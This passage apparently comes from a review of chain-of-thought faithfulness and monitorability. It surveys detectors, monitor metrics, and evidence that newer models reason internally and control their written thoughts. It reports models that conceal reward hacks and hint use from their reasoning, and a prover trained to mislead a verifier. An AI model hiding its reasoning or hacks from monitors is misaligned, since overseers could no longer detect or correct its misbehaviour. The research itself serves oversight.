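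Existing detectors are also unreliable in practice. Mohammad and colleagues compared them on 14,996 chains of thought from eight models. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a faithful example above an unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Every existing detector's score fell by at least 0.15 when the researchers changed the subject, model or language. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in a new language. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' outputs came from random variation between runs. The researchers' own detector was more stable, but it returned no result for 51% of the examples. Even these scores depend on constructed labels or expert judgment, because nobody can observe faithfulness directly.

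### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers often want to know whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect misbehavior, a property called *monitorability*. This is a narrower question than whether the reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that the link from the computation to the written reasoning and the link from that reasoning to the monitor each have their own limits. A monitor can detect a planned theft from an incomplete account of the computation, and may fail to understand a complete account that is too long or obscure.

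*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor with tests that multiply two rates: the share of misbehavior it catches and the share of acceptable behavior it correctly clears. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it never clears anything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduces these tests, reports that reading the reasoning was far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, though it didn't catch everything. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, so a developer can improve monitorability by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy.

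More recent models appear harder to monitor. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines two factors that may affect monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to model architecture. The other is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs can both increase that control. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect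 models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

A model that can't work out intermediate results internally must write them down in some form to reach its answer. Once it can work them out internally, the text may still be accurate, but the answer no longer depends on it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning internally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

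The evidence on control is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that more post-training and longer reasoning reduced it further. The November study found that some kinds of post-training can increase it. Control also varies between companies' models. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist.

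Neither ability proves that a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. A person who can do sums in her head may still write down her working honestly. But both abilities make unfaithful reasoning easier, so finding that one model's reasoning is faithful is only weak evidence that its successors' reasoning will be.

### The cost of reasoning that others can check

Another response is to make reasoning easy to check, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. If a reader can confirm every step of a proof, the conclusion is sound however the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

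Researchers trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, had two roles. In its helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to mislead, and the helpful prover learned to write solutions that a better verifier would accept.

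People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions during training. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved about twice as much as it did with training for checkability, but people found the solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The tax was measured with one training method, and it doesn't establish a limit. Grade-school problems have short solutions that people can check, so a model could in principle answer all of them correctly and explain each answer clearly. A developer might avoid the tax by training one model only to find correct answers and another to rewrite its solutions so that people can follow them.

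That approach would also separate checkability from faithfulness, because the rewritten solution could be a valid argument unrelated to how the first model found the answer. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem. It matters more when a model recommends a candidate for a job, because a sensible argument for the recommendation doesn't show that the model ignored the candidate's sex. Checkable reasoning can therefore replace faithful reasoning only where the argument is enough to establish the conclusion.

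### How training changes written reasoning

Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it less informative. If graders dislike reasoning that mentions using a shortcut, training can make those mentions rarer without reducing the use of the shortcut. The covariance argument for human preferences applies here too, since the reward depends on the text, while faithfulness also depends on the model's computation.

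Cheng quotes an example of this effect from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In one training run, the grading put pressure on the model's written thoughts. The researchers looked for *reward hacks*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, and signs of hacking in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison suggests that the pressure on the thoughts made the model less likely to mention its hacks, though it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model.

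Mild or accidental pressure on written reasoning may have little effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded this reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough pressure would make reasoning less informative, and it aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning.

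Reasoning can be unfaithful even when training doesn't grade it. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning based only on final answers at first made a model more likely to acknowledge the hints it used. The rate then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. They also trained models on tasks where a hint offered an easy way to get an undeserved reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

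Training can also target informative reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains of thought that provide more mutual information about the model's own output. In simplified form, for a question *x*, reasoning *c* and answer *y*, this quantity is

*I*(*y*; *c* | *x*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) − *H*(*y* | *x*, *c*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer in bits. If a model answers "yes" or "no" equally often, and its reasoning always lets a reader predict which, the reasoning provides one bit.

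This method needs no human labels and no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular grader. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the answer.

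A chain of thought can have high mutual information with the answer without being faithful to the computation. One containing only "I'm going to answer yes" would provide the full bit of information about a yes-or-no answer but give no reason for it. Rewarding mutual information can make a model's behavior easier to predict, but confirming why it gave an answer would still require evidence from inside the model or from further experiments.
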